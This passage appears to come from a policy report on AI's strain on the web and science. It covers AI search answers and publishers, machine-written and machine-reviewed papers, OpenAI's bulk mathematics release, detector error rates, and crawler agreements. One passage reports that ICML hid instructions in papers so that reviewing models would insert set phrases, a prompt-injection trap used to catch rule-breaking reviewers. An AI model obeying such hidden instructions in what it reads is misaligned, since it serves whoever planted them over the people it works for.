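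The experiment helps publishers with only one part of such a case, by showing that overviews replace visits. Agarwal and Sen point out that an antitrust plaintiff also has to define the market and prove that Google unlawfully excluded competitors. In a copyright case, evidence that the answers replace the originals could weaken a fair use defence, but the publisher still has to show that Google copied protected text. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a site that lists opening times or boiling points has a weaker claim than a magazine. Even a publisher that won might receive only money for past losses, and few small sites could afford to sue.

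### Why competition law works as a lever

Google is the keeper in the case of mass-produced pages, where the operators are content farms, but it is the operator in the case of AI answers, where the keepers are publishers. The table shows the scores for both cases on the usual scale.

| Condition | Mass-produced pages | Google's AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Few, identifiable operators | 0 | 2 |
| Harm that outsiders can measure and trace | 1 | 1 |
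| Cheap fix | 0 | 1 |
| Keepers with one voice | 2 | 1 |
| Usable lever | 2 | 2 |
| Operator depends on the resource | 1 | 2 |
| Rules for totals and future products | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 14 | 7 | 10 |

Mass-produced pages have no easy fix because content farms' whole business is publishing in volume. But Google can act without the farms' cooperation, and the farms need its rankings. The likely result is a long contest in which each Google update removes some spam and new farms produce more.

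AI answers score well partly because Google depends on the web for both its search results and its AI answers. This dependence has not been enough to protect publishers, probably because the loss of content is gradual while Google benefits immediately. Google loses a point on the fix because it could easily provide better links and an opt-out, but showing fewer overviews would mean giving up a product central to its search. The British rules also cover Google's future AI products, but they don't limit how many searches get an AI answer.

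Publishers' dependence on Google makes them weak, but it also gives them leverage under competition law, which exists to restrain companies that their trading partners can't avoid. The CMA's powers plainly cover how Google treats the sites in its search results, whereas the FCC had to ask whether its power over radio extended to reflected light. Competition law would not have helped astronomers, even though SpaceX operates most active satellites, because it protects a company's customers, suppliers and rivals, and an observatory is none of these.

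Competition law can't stop content farms from crowding search results, because none of them is dominant. It also leaves out smaller companies whose assistants answer questions from the same pages, and Google complained to the CMA that the rules could place it "under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". If people move from Google to those assistants, publishers will lose visits to companies that the CMA has not designated. Publishers would then have to rely on copyright law or on charging crawlers for access.

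## Protecting journals and peer review from machine-written submissions

Journals, conferences and repositories have more leverage than most websites because they can refuse papers, and researchers' careers depend on getting papers accepted. But somebody has to look at a paper before refusing it, and language models have sped up writing papers far more than checking them.

Rising submissions are straining arXiv, the largest repository of preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission belongs there, without reviewing it in depth. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, monthly submissions about doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then about doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also produced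 almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions.

### How many papers involve a language model

These totals don't show how many papers a model wrote, because some of the growth comes from people doing more research. Liang and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared word frequencies before and after ChatGPT's release and estimated that models had modified about 22 percent of the sentences in computer science abstracts by September 2024.

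A more recent count, *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026), relies on what authors disclose. A mathematician at Ghent University checked all the new papers in two branches of mathematics that appeared on arXiv during one week of September 2026. Of the 152 papers, 53 stated that the authors had used AI for the mathematics itself, 8 that they had used it only for other tasks such as language, and 6 that they had not used it. The other 85 said nothing. So at least 35 percent of the papers used AI for the mathematics, or 91 percent if all of those 85 did too.

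A high share of AI-assisted submissions is not alarming in itself, since a mathematician may use a model to find a proof and then check every line. The harm comes from papers nobody checked, and there is no good count of those.

### More papers, and polish that misleads

The best evidence on output per author comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025). They analysed 2.1 million preprints from three repositories, dated between January 2018 and June 2024. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and used the differences in vocabulary to identify later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. They counted authors as adopters from their first such paper, and compared them with similar researchers who showed no sign of using a model.

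Adopters went on to post 36 percent more papers on arXiv, 53 percent more on bioRxiv (a biology repository) and 60 percent more on SSRN (mainly social science and law). The study does not prove that the models caused the whole increase. Researchers who are already writing more papers have more chances to be flagged by the detector, so some of the rise may predate adoption. But these adopters were using the models of 2023 and early 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

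Kusumegi and colleagues also looked at how writing relates to quality, using later publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. Papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of a language model's help, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, followed the same pattern.

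Editors used to be able to treat sophisticated prose as a sign that an author had spent a long time on the work. Now anyone can produce it in seconds with a language model, though assisted papers aren't necessarily worse on average. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on the author's reputation or university instead, which would hurt the newcomers whom the models had helped.

### Invented references, formulaic papers and machine-written reviews

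Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells detection software, reported at least 100 invented citations in about 50 of the more than 4,800 accepted papers it had checked from the NeurIPS machine learning conference. That is only about 1 percent of the papers, but each had got past several expert reviewers. Kusumegi and colleagues counted only citations they could confirm as real, so their study doesn't measure invented ones. One of them says in CEP's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that a separate project on invented citations is under way.

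Formulaic papers are harder to catch because their data and references are usually real. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *PLOS Biology*, examined papers that used NHANES, a large public survey of Americans' health, to link one factor to one disease. Journals published about four such papers a year between 2014 and 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. This method is easy to automate and produces false results. If researchers test 200 unrelated pairs of factor and disease at the usual 5 percent threshold, about ten will look significant by chance, and each can become a paper. The timing suggests that language models contributed, though paper mills, which sell authorship, could have driven much of the growth.

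Reviewers use models too. Pangram's detector, also used in the studies of web text, flagged about 21 percent of the roughly 75,800 reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference as written by models. Even if it wrongly flagged 1 percent of human reviews, false positives would account for only about 600 of the roughly 16,000 flags. Authors who get such reviews lose the human judgement that the conference promised, and editors lose one of the few checks on machine-written papers.

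### Why an agreement with AI companies would miss most of this

In all these cases the operator is an author or a reviewer using a general-purpose tool. An AI company cannot tell from a request to tidy a paragraph whether it comes from a careful scientist or from someone who has never read the paper. A watermark would at most show that a model had produced the words, and anyone who wanted to avoid it could use another model. Companies could still reduce invented references by having their assistants look up each source before citing it.

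A company-level agreement makes more sense when the company itself is the author, as OpenAI was in October 2026.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 21 September OpenAI announced that a model it had begun training in late August had solved more than 100 long-standing problems across mathematics. The announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, also described an outside group, AGMAI, that would advise on releasing the results. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead. AGMAI has nine members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Hairer, another member, explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from the usual confidentiality rules.

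AGMAI asked mathematicians how a lab should release such results and received more than 600 replies. It published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. A week later, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. The table compares AGMAI's main technical requests with what OpenAI did, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

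| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Used an unreleased model |
| Papers in a repository that no AI lab controls | Posted them in its own repository on GitHub |
| Prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for each result | Gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average time |
| Computer-checked proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete ones for 42 percent |
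| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | Said that it had tried about 4,000 |

OpenAI did follow AGMAI's request to release results as soon as possible, without waiting until a person understood them. According to *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on *Nature*'s coverage, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London defended this approach, arguing that people waste effort when they keep working on theorems that already have a proof.

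Other mathematicians were angry. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026). AGMAI's own members described it as "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026).

The most developed criticism is *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026). DeMillo and Lipton, both computer scientists, argued in 1979 that people come to believe a theorem only after they have read, criticised and reused its proof. On this view, human attention is the scarce resource, and a company that posts hundreds of dense papers at once pollutes the literature even if the papers are right.

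The argument is strongest on understanding and weaker on correctness. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three papers because one contained a sign error that broke it and the other two depended on it. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 more. But to check the correctness of a proof that comes with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every logical step, a mathematician only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. One of the most important results limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern the spacing of the prime numbers, can lie. The paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is nine lines.

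Mathematicians have not ignored the results either. Leech and colleagues point to a follow-up paper on the zeta function that appeared within days, so DeMillo and Lipton's phrase "dead logical artifacts" already seems wrong for the best results. It may suit those that nobody has a reason to follow up.

The release was small, less than 2 percent of what arXiv receives in a month. It was a burden because it was concentrated in one discipline on one day and had no author who could answer questions. Some researchers also lost credit for problems they were close to solving. AGMAI therefore wants the labs to fund the work of understanding the results, through existing non-profit institutions so that the labs cannot direct the money.

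arXiv had no say in any of this. Its new cap of two submissions a month had taken effect five days earlier, and a single submitter would have needed 30 years to post all 722 papers under it. But the cap covers only arXiv, and OpenAI used GitHub. In Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, a mathematician in Naples proposes a separate website where people could examine, correct and attribute such results. That would keep unchecked machine mathematics out of the ordinary queue, provided enough mathematicians volunteered to read it.

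### The arithmetic of detection

The simplest defence against machine-written papers would be to run every submission through a detector and reject whatever it flags. Suppose a repository receives 20,000 papers, 10 percent of them written by a model, and the detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The repository would then reject 1,800 machine-written papers and 180 others.

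- Of the 2,000 machine-written papers, it flags 1,800 and misses 200.
- Of the 18,000 human papers, it flags 180.
- It therefore flags 1,980 papers, of which 180, or 9 percent, are wrong.

About one in eleven accused authors would be innocent. That share depends heavily on how common machine-written papers are and how good the detector is, as the table shows for the same 20,000 papers.

| Machine-written share | Detector catches | Detector wrongly flags | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
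|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 1,800 | 180 | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 180 | 198 | 52% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 4.5% | 1,450 | 810 | 36% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% | 60 | 360 | 86% |

The third row uses the rates that researchers measured for Pangram on English web pages, which may differ from its rates on papers. The last row is based on *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025), which tested four detectors on 100 scientific abstracts and on versions that language models had polished. The most cautious detector wrongly flagged 2 of the originals and caught at most 3 abstracts in each polished set. The least cautious flagged 18 of the originals and 22 to 28 abstracts in each of three polished sets. This is a hard test, because people had written the abstracts and the models had only edited them. But editing is the most common and least harmful use of language models in papers,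 so penalties based on a detector that caught it would mostly fall on people who had done little harm.

With a 1 percent false alarm rate, a researcher who submits ten honest papers has nearly a 10 percent chance of being wrongly accused at least once. If a moderator spent half an hour on each of the 1,980 flagged papers, the checks would take 990 hours, more than half a working year.

As with web pages, detectors are therefore useful for estimating totals, and perhaps for deciding which papers to look at first, but not for judging an individual author. A keeper that wants to punish people needs evidence with almost no false alarms. The two kinds are obvious leftovers, such as an invented reference, and traps. ICML, another machine learning conference, hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers for its 2026 meeting, so that a model asked to review one would insert particular phrases.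 It then rejected almost 500 papers whose authors had broken a promise not to use models when reviewing for the conference. These traps work only until reviewers learn to look for them.

### What arXiv has tried

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year, and Gault (2026) gives the sequence. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. These are the easiest papers for a model to write, since they need no new results.

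In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Previously, they needed only an academic email address. Endorsers have a reason to look at the work because their own reputations are at stake. The rule most delays newcomers without contacts, and it probably hurts honest ones more than cheats, who can trade endorsements with one another.

In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked model output. Its scientific director says a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or a leftover model-generated instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, 2026).

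A ban can deter people even if arXiv catches few of them. Suppose that an author gains one extra paper by skipping the checks, and that a ban costs a year's worth of papers. The risk is not worth taking if

p × n > 1

where p is the chance of getting caught and n is the number of papers the author would otherwise post that year. For someone who posts 24 a year, a 4.2 percent chance of getting caught is enough. For someone who posts two, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. The ban therefore bears hardest on prolific authors. These are the people arXiv most wants to reach, since Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, says that a relatively small group takes up a disproportionate share of moderators' time.

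The **submission cap** followed on 1 October. Each person may now submit up to two papers a calendar month and have up to three under consideration at once. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a mathematicians' social network, the cap covers all subjects and counts rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blog, predicts that large collaborations will get round the cap by taking turns to submit. Five co-authors could post ten papers a month without breaking the rule.

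Avasthi's (2026) more basic objection is that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteers have rather than how much science people are doing. That is a fair criticism of a permanent cap, but arXiv calls this one a stopgap while it improves its tools. Prolific researchers can also still post elsewhere.

*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in the cap's first month. Like other per-unit limits, the cap does not restrict the total. At two papers each, that many submissions require at least 21,076 submitters, and the cap does not limit how many people can submit. One month is too short to judge the cap, and the total may be the wrong test of a rule meant to share out moderators' time. The number of submissions from the most prolific authors and the delay for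 everyone else would be better measures.

### Disclosure, reference checks, fees and AI reviewers

Under **disclosure rules**, authors state how they used AI. arXiv already requires this, yet more than half of the papers in De Bie's count had no statement. Springer told a journal board on which De Bie serves that it will make statements compulsory for all new submissions by the end of 2026. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), the computer scientist Kretschmer argues that every journal and conference should require detailed statements. De Bie would like authors to name the model and say which theorems it worked on and in what capacity.

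A rule like this can't stop anyone who is willing to lie, and people who submit text they haven't read are unlikely to describe it carefully. But it helps honest readers see where to look harder, and it makes misconduct easier to punish because a false statement is a clear offence. Asking authors also has some effect. De Bie emailed them about all 152 papers and received 33 replies, including several promises to add a statement. The emails took so long to write that De Bie dropped a plan to repeat the exercise for a second week.

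**Reference checking** takes the least work of the remedies on the list. Software can look up each title in a public database and pass any it can't find to a person, who checks whether the cause is a typing error, an old book or unpublished work. Journals should do this routinely before sending a paper to reviewers. It will catch fewer machine-written papers over time, because newer assistants search the web and mostly cite real sources, though those sources may not support the claims.

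**Submission fees** would raise the author's cost of submitting in Bergstrom and Gross's model. Language models have lowered that cost, so more papers with little chance of acceptance have become worth submitting. Suppose a publication is worth $2,000 to an author and submitting takes $20 worth of time. A paper with a 5 percent chance of acceptance has an expected value of $100, so the author submits it. A $100 fee would bring the total cost to $120, so the author would hold that paper back but still submit one with a 30 percent chance, which has an expected value of $600.

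Many economics and finance journals already charge for submission. Open-access journals that charge authors usually do so only after acceptance, which does little to discourage weak papers and rewards the publisher for accepting them. A flat fee is also unfair, since $100 is much harder for a student in a poor country to pay than for a funded laboratory. A deposit that the journal returns to every author whose paper passes a basic check would remove most of that unfairness.

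**AI-assisted screening** would use the technology behind machine-written submissions to help check them. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest "reviewer agents" that flag inconsistent methods and verify claims, but say it is uncertain whether these would help or cause new problems. In the best test so far, a randomised trial run by ICLR's organisers in 2025, a model commented privately on reviewers' drafts, pointing out vague or mistaken remarks. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and people still made the decisions. Letting a model reject papers by itself would be riskier, because authors would soon learn to write papers that would get past it.

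### How AI improves the literature

Rules that treated every use of a model as misconduct would do damage, because some researchers benefit greatly from using one. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated authors' backgrounds from their names and institutions. Output rose by 43 to 89 percent, depending on the repository, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24 to 46 percent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Researchers writing in a second language seem to have gained the most.

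Adopters also cited more books, more recent work and slightly less famous papers. This seems to conflict with a study in *Nature*, described in the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, which found that AI tools expand what individual scientists can do but narrow the focus of science as a whole. The findings can both be true if each researcher reads more widely while all of them turn to questions for which plenty of data already exists.

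AI also finds things that authors miss. One mathematician told De Bie that a model had found a link between the mathematician's thesis and one of their later papers. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge, and that nobody should keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

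Computer-checked proofs may help peer review the most, because they move the checking from the reviewer to the author. A journal could require a Lean certificate with any long proof that a model produced, and its reviewers could then concentrate on whether the result is interesting and clearly explained. Most sciences have no equivalent, since no program can confirm that somebody carried out an experiment. Journals in those fields could still ask for the data and code, so that a program can rerun the analysis.

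### Scoring authors and companies

The table uses the same 0-to-2 scale as before. The operators in the first column are the authors and reviewers who use models, and the operator in the second is a company that releases its own results in bulk.

| Condition | Authors and reviewers | Bulk release by a company |
|---|---|---|
| Few, identifiable operators | 1 | 2 |
| Harm that outsiders can measure and trace | 1 | 2 |
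| Cheap fix | 1 | 2 |
| Keepers with one voice | 1 | 1 |
| Usable lever | 2 | 1 |
| Operator depends on the resource | 1 | 1 |
| Rules for totals and future products | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 14 | 8 | 9 |

There are hundreds of thousands of authors, but they sign their papers, so they meet the first condition better than disguised crawlers do. Checking the text and references takes a careful author little work, but requiring it removes the whole advantage of mass production. Keepers have strong leverage because a paper that nobody accepts is worth little to its author. arXiv's rules apply whatever model an author uses, so they also cover future models, but no keeper has limited total submissions to what its reviewers have time to review.

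These scores suggest that papers with invented references will become rare at the venues that check for them, while the number of competent but unimportant papers keeps rising. Only a reader can tell when a correct paper adds nothing, and none of the listed rules catches such papers.

A company that releases results in bulk could easily meet most of AGMAI's requests, but the group can only advise. OpenAI wanted mathematicians' approval enough to consult them, and it followed the advice that suited its plans. Mathematicians could withhold that approval more effectively if they agreed on their demands, but AGMAI wanted the results released quickly, while the Association for Human Mathematics rejects the whole model of publication. The next laboratory to release hundreds of results will probably document them better, but it will still decide when and where to release them, and how many.

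## Writing an agreement and finding an authority to back it

An agreement could govern how the large AI companies treat open archives, but it cannot stop crawlers whose operators hide their identity. Suppose 50 university repositories want an agreement with a company that runs a training crawler, a fetcher for its assistant and some agents. They would do best to negotiate together through a body such as COAR or OpenAIRE. The limits and fees in this example are illustrative.

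### Who is bound, and by what measure

The agreement should bind the company, its subsidiaries and its contractors. It should also bar the company from buying pages from anyone who broke the same rules to collect them. Otherwise the company could switch off its own crawler and hire someone else's. Satellite operators' promises have a similar gap, because they cover the satellites but not the rocket stages left in orbit after launch. Rayworth and colleagues found that Long March rocket bodies were brighter than the limit on 97 percent of recorded passes.

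Any other developer should be able to sign the agreement on the same terms, because an open repository that favored one company would defeat its purpose. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) warn in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* that technology firms are locking up data through exclusive agreements.

The repository should measure the company's use in processor time, since a search with unusual filters can take far more of it than an ordinary page. It can work this out from its own logs. The NSF and SpaceX agreed to cooperate on optical astronomy only "to the extent practicable", which nobody can measure.

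### Per-company and total limits

A repository whose server has 16 processor cores has 16 × 300, or 4,800, core-seconds of computing available in any five minutes. If it lets AI companies use a fifth of that in total, they share 960 core-seconds. With ten companies signed up, each gets 96.

If an ordinary page takes 0.2 core-seconds, the limit would let one company fetch 480 pages in five minutes, or 1.6 a second. At that rate it could copy a collection of 500,000 pages in less than four days, so the limit would not keep anyone from the material. It would still change a great deal, because a single deep-crawling bot can take 40 percent of a repository's bandwidth, according to OpenAIRE's *Compliance and Policy Sandbox*.

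The window has to be short because a swarm can fill a server within twenty minutes, which a daily average would hide. When an eleventh company signs, the total stays at 960 and each company's share falls to 87. Brightness limits don't cap the total across companies, so Starlink could exceed the limit on only a quarter of its possible passes and still account for about two thirds of all recorded passes that were too bright.

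### Data sharing and outside monitoring

The company should sign its crawlers' requests, publish their names and network addresses, announce changes in advance, and give the repositories a named person to call when something breaks. It should also report how many of its answers drew on each repository, because only the company can count them.

Astronomers have lost time because they did not get such notice. In the first half of 2024, observers measured SpaceX's new direct-to-phone satellites and found them very bright. SpaceX then told them that the satellites were still in testing and had not yet turned to the positions that reduce their brightness. Mallama, Cole and colleagues had to repeat the work in *Characterization of Starlink Direct-to-Cell Satellites In Brightness Mitigation Mode* (2025).

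An outside monitor should compare the company's figures with the repositories' logs and plant unique test pages to catch undeclared crawling. The safety chapter of the EU's code for AI models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), has a usable definition of independence, under which the evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The company's fees could pay for the monitor if the repositories chose it and held the money. A monitor would have helped in January 2026, when the FCC found that SpaceX's commitments to astronomers "continue to be sufficient". The FCC cited mainly its own earlier orders and SpaceX's reports, and set no brightness figure.

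### Future products and payment

The limits should cover every program that requests pages for the company, with no extra allowance for new ones. Otherwise the next kind of fetcher will fall outside the rules, as the last one did with robots.txt. No such limit covered accidental radio noise when SpaceX changed its satellite design, and the second generation was much noisier than the first.

Charging by the page rewards a repository for letting companies crawl it wastefully, even though it looks like the fairest form of payment. Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, gives $0.001 a page as the bottom of the range. At that price, a company that used its full allowance of 138,240 pages a day would pay one repository about $50,000 a year. If the repository supplied a list of changed pages, the company might need only 5,000 pages a month and would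 pay $5 a month.

A flat annual fee avoids this. At $20,000 per repository, the group would receive $1 million a year. That is small compared with the direct deals Rijo reports, which are mostly with the largest publishers and worth up to $50 million a year. Developers with less revenue should pay less, and academic researchers should pay nothing. The repositories should take legal advice before setting a price together, because competition law can treat joint pricing as a cartel. If satellite operators had paid a fee, the IAU's centre would not have had to rely on volunteers, who cannot check every company.

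### Breach and expiry

Penalties should start small and apply automatically. If the company exceeds its share, the repository could halve it for a day. After three breaches in a month, the company would lose its bulk copies for 30 days, and after that it would owe a fixed sum that a court could enforce. Regulators in the Iridium dispute had no steps between complaining and revoking a licence, so the interference outlasted the deadline by many years.

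The FCC's treatment of dead satellites is a better model. The FCC adds up the years that each second-generation Starlink remains in its working orbit after failing there. If the total for all failed satellites passes 100, SpaceX must stop launching more, and no official has to decide whether to punish it. SpaceX has supported the same condition for other operators.

The agreement should last two years, and its limits should stay in force while the two sides negotiate a new one. A short term gives the company a reason to keep its promises. The FCC gave up that leverage when it approved a million SpaceX satellites at once. The company's duty to remove withdrawn papers from its collection should continue after the agreement expires.

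### What the repositories can offer

Repositories have little content to withhold. Authors Alliance's *Institutional Repositories and AI Scraping* explains that an open repository without robust barriers usually permits AI training by default.

Repositories can offer a better service than scraping by supplying bulk copies, reliable dates and version histories, and a feed of new, changed and withdrawn papers. There is already some demand for this. *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026) reports that, according to Cloudflare's chief executive, OpenAI pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages change. If 5,000 of a repository's 500,000 pages change in a month, a feed saves 99 percent of the fetches in a monthly recrawl. Withdrawal notices may be even more valuable, since companies don't want their assistants to recommend withdrawn papers.

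The offer is attractive only if anonymous scraping is slow, so the repositories need to set low limits for unidentified visitors before they negotiate. They may also need a broker. Invest in Open Infrastructure (2026), which supports open research services, has surveyed ways to bring AI companies and open collections together.

### What an authority may consider

A company can decline to sign, so the repositories would be in a much stronger position if a public authority could require an agreement. Astronomers found that the size of the harm did not matter if it fell outside the authority's remit. In letters to two members of Congress in July 2026, the FCC's chairman, Carr (2026), listed the four areas of authority behind the agency's review of space applications: harmful interference, efficient use of spectrum, foreign ownership and orbital debris. Harm to optical astronomy is not among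 them. When it approved the space mirror, the FCC had also said that new duties for a whole industry should normally come from general rules, not from conditions on one licence.

AI regulators have limits of their own, and three of them seem the likeliest candidates.

### The EU AI Act and systemic risk

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine the companies that supply them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

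Under the AI Act, companies with the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those that stem from a model's development. Crawling for training data is part of development, but the risk it poses to repositories must also meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces. The risk must be specific to the model's high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

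Overload caused by crawlers collecting training data fails the first part of this test, because the damage is the same however capable the resulting model is. An agent that overloads an archive while carrying out a user's request is more likely to pass, since that harm comes from what the model can do.

Contamination fits better still, because damage to the scientific literature spreads widely and is plausibly harm to society as a whole. The company's best reply would be that cheap, older models also write web spam, so the risk is not specific to advanced ones. That reply works for spam such as roofing advice, but much less well for research papers, which weaker models write less convincingly.

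The code's general list of risk types is equally broad. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples ranging from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. But the code's reporting rules are poorly suited to archives. A company has two days to report that its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A repository that recovers after a restart has not suffered an irreversible disruption, and few governments would call it critical infrastructure.

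The Commission could therefore consider contamination without stretching the law, whereas the FCC said it could not do the same for light. But the Commission has not listed the harm explicitly, and it could more easily require a company to reduce a risk than to sign a contract with a particular group. Repositories also lack the formal right to complain that the Act gives to businesses that build on a model. They could take their evidence to the Act's scientific panel, which can alert the Commission. The code's copyright commitments deal with crawlers more directly, but only with those that collect training data.

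### US access to models before release

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October article on the legal site Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

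This shows that the government can stop a model's release, which is one of the strongest measures available, but the legal basis for doing so is a poor fit for the repositories' complaint. Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, and a crashed university archive has little to do with either. They also govern who may receive a technology, whereas the repositories object to how a company gathered its data.

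The process would also shut repositories out. The FCC rejected the objections to the space mirror, but it published and answered them. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the access framework, so a repository could not find out what terms to comment on.

### Consumer protection law

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News, the commission asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

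The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Crawlers that overload a repository do not fit this test easily. The FTC has protected small organisations from dishonest suppliers, but a repository buys nothing from a crawler's owner. The repository's readers are consumers, and they lose access when the site fails, but each of them loses very little. The test fits the diversion of readers to AI answers even less well, because people who get an answer without visiting the source often feel well served.

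A deception claim has a better chance of succeeding. If a company publicly promises that its crawlers respect a site's limits, but they don't, the FTC could argue that the company misled people who relied on the promise. The agency has long used this argument against companies that break their own privacy policies. It would have to show that the promise mattered to someone's decisions, which would be easier if a repository had left its archive open because of the promise.

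The FTC therefore probably can't make a company sign an agreement, but it might help enforce one, so the repositories should insist that the company publish its commitments on its own website. A company that settles with the FTC usually accepts an order lasting many years and can be fined for each later breach.

### A levy on AI companies

If no authority will require an agreement, governments could still make AI companies pay. Keller (2025), in *Beyond AI and copyright*, proposes a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. The money would go to creators, public broadcasters, libraries and museums, open content platforms and publicly funded AI models.

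Keller sets out conditions for such a levy in Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons*. The most important for repositories is that the money must reach people and institutions outside the copyright system. A December 2025 working paper by India's government also proposed payments linked to revenue, but only to registered rights-holders, so a repository of openly licensed papers would get nothing. A British proposal, *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), would make payment and audits a condition of access to the UK market, but it is similarly limited because its aim is to sustain the creative industries.

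The usual objection to making AI companies pay, that only the largest can afford it, applies strongly to fixed fees. A $50 million content deal is a quarter of a percent of sales for a company that sells $20 billion a year, but a start-up with $20 million in sales could not pay it. A 1 percent levy on sales would cost the large company $200 million and the start-up $200,000. Keller would also exempt research and open-source development. A company could then give its model away and earn its money from services around it, so the law would have to say what counts as commercial.

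Downes (2025), a Canadian education researcher, objects on democratic grounds that earmarking money for chosen groups takes the decision away from ordinary budgets, and asks, "why privilege these groups?" The reason to privilege repositories is that AI companies impose costs on them directly, which is not true of every worthy cause.

The most serious objection to a levy is that it can let companies carry on as before. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, has proposed a revenue-based levy on all commercial providers in Europe. In return, developers would be protected from liability for training on online material. The payments would support new content and the cultural sectors, but repositories would lose some of the little legal leverage they have. A levy should not weaken repositories' right to limit traffic.

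### Public funding

Governments and charities already pay for much of the open literature. In 2023 the Simons Foundation, a private charity, and the NSF together gave arXiv more than $10 million, partly to modernise its software and move it to cloud servers. Such funding spares a repository from having to negotiate with anyone and lets all small developers keep using the archive at no extra cost.

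But the taxpayer then covers a cost that AI companies cause. Extra servers also do not reduce demand, and crawler owners may download more from a faster archive. With fetches for AI assistants growing more than fifteenfold in a year, a repository that used a grant to double its capacity could use up the increase within months. Public funding makes more sense for things that every user needs, such as bulk copies and change feeds, than for keeping up with crawlers.

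### Damages and settlements

The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit, which Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle by paying authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The judge had ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Repositories could not expect anything similar, because their papers are free to download and they usually don't own the copyright.

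*The New York Times* has a stronger case against OpenAI and Microsoft than an open repository would, because an open repository has no paywall to get around. *AI is consuming human knowledge* (Wagman, 2026) quotes unsealed court filings in which an OpenAI researcher described "a hack to get around nytimes paywall". OpenAI and Microsoft say that their use is fair.

Settlements also entrench large companies more than a levy would, since few start-ups could survive a $1.5 billion bill. Such settlements compensate for past copying but do not limit what companies do next.

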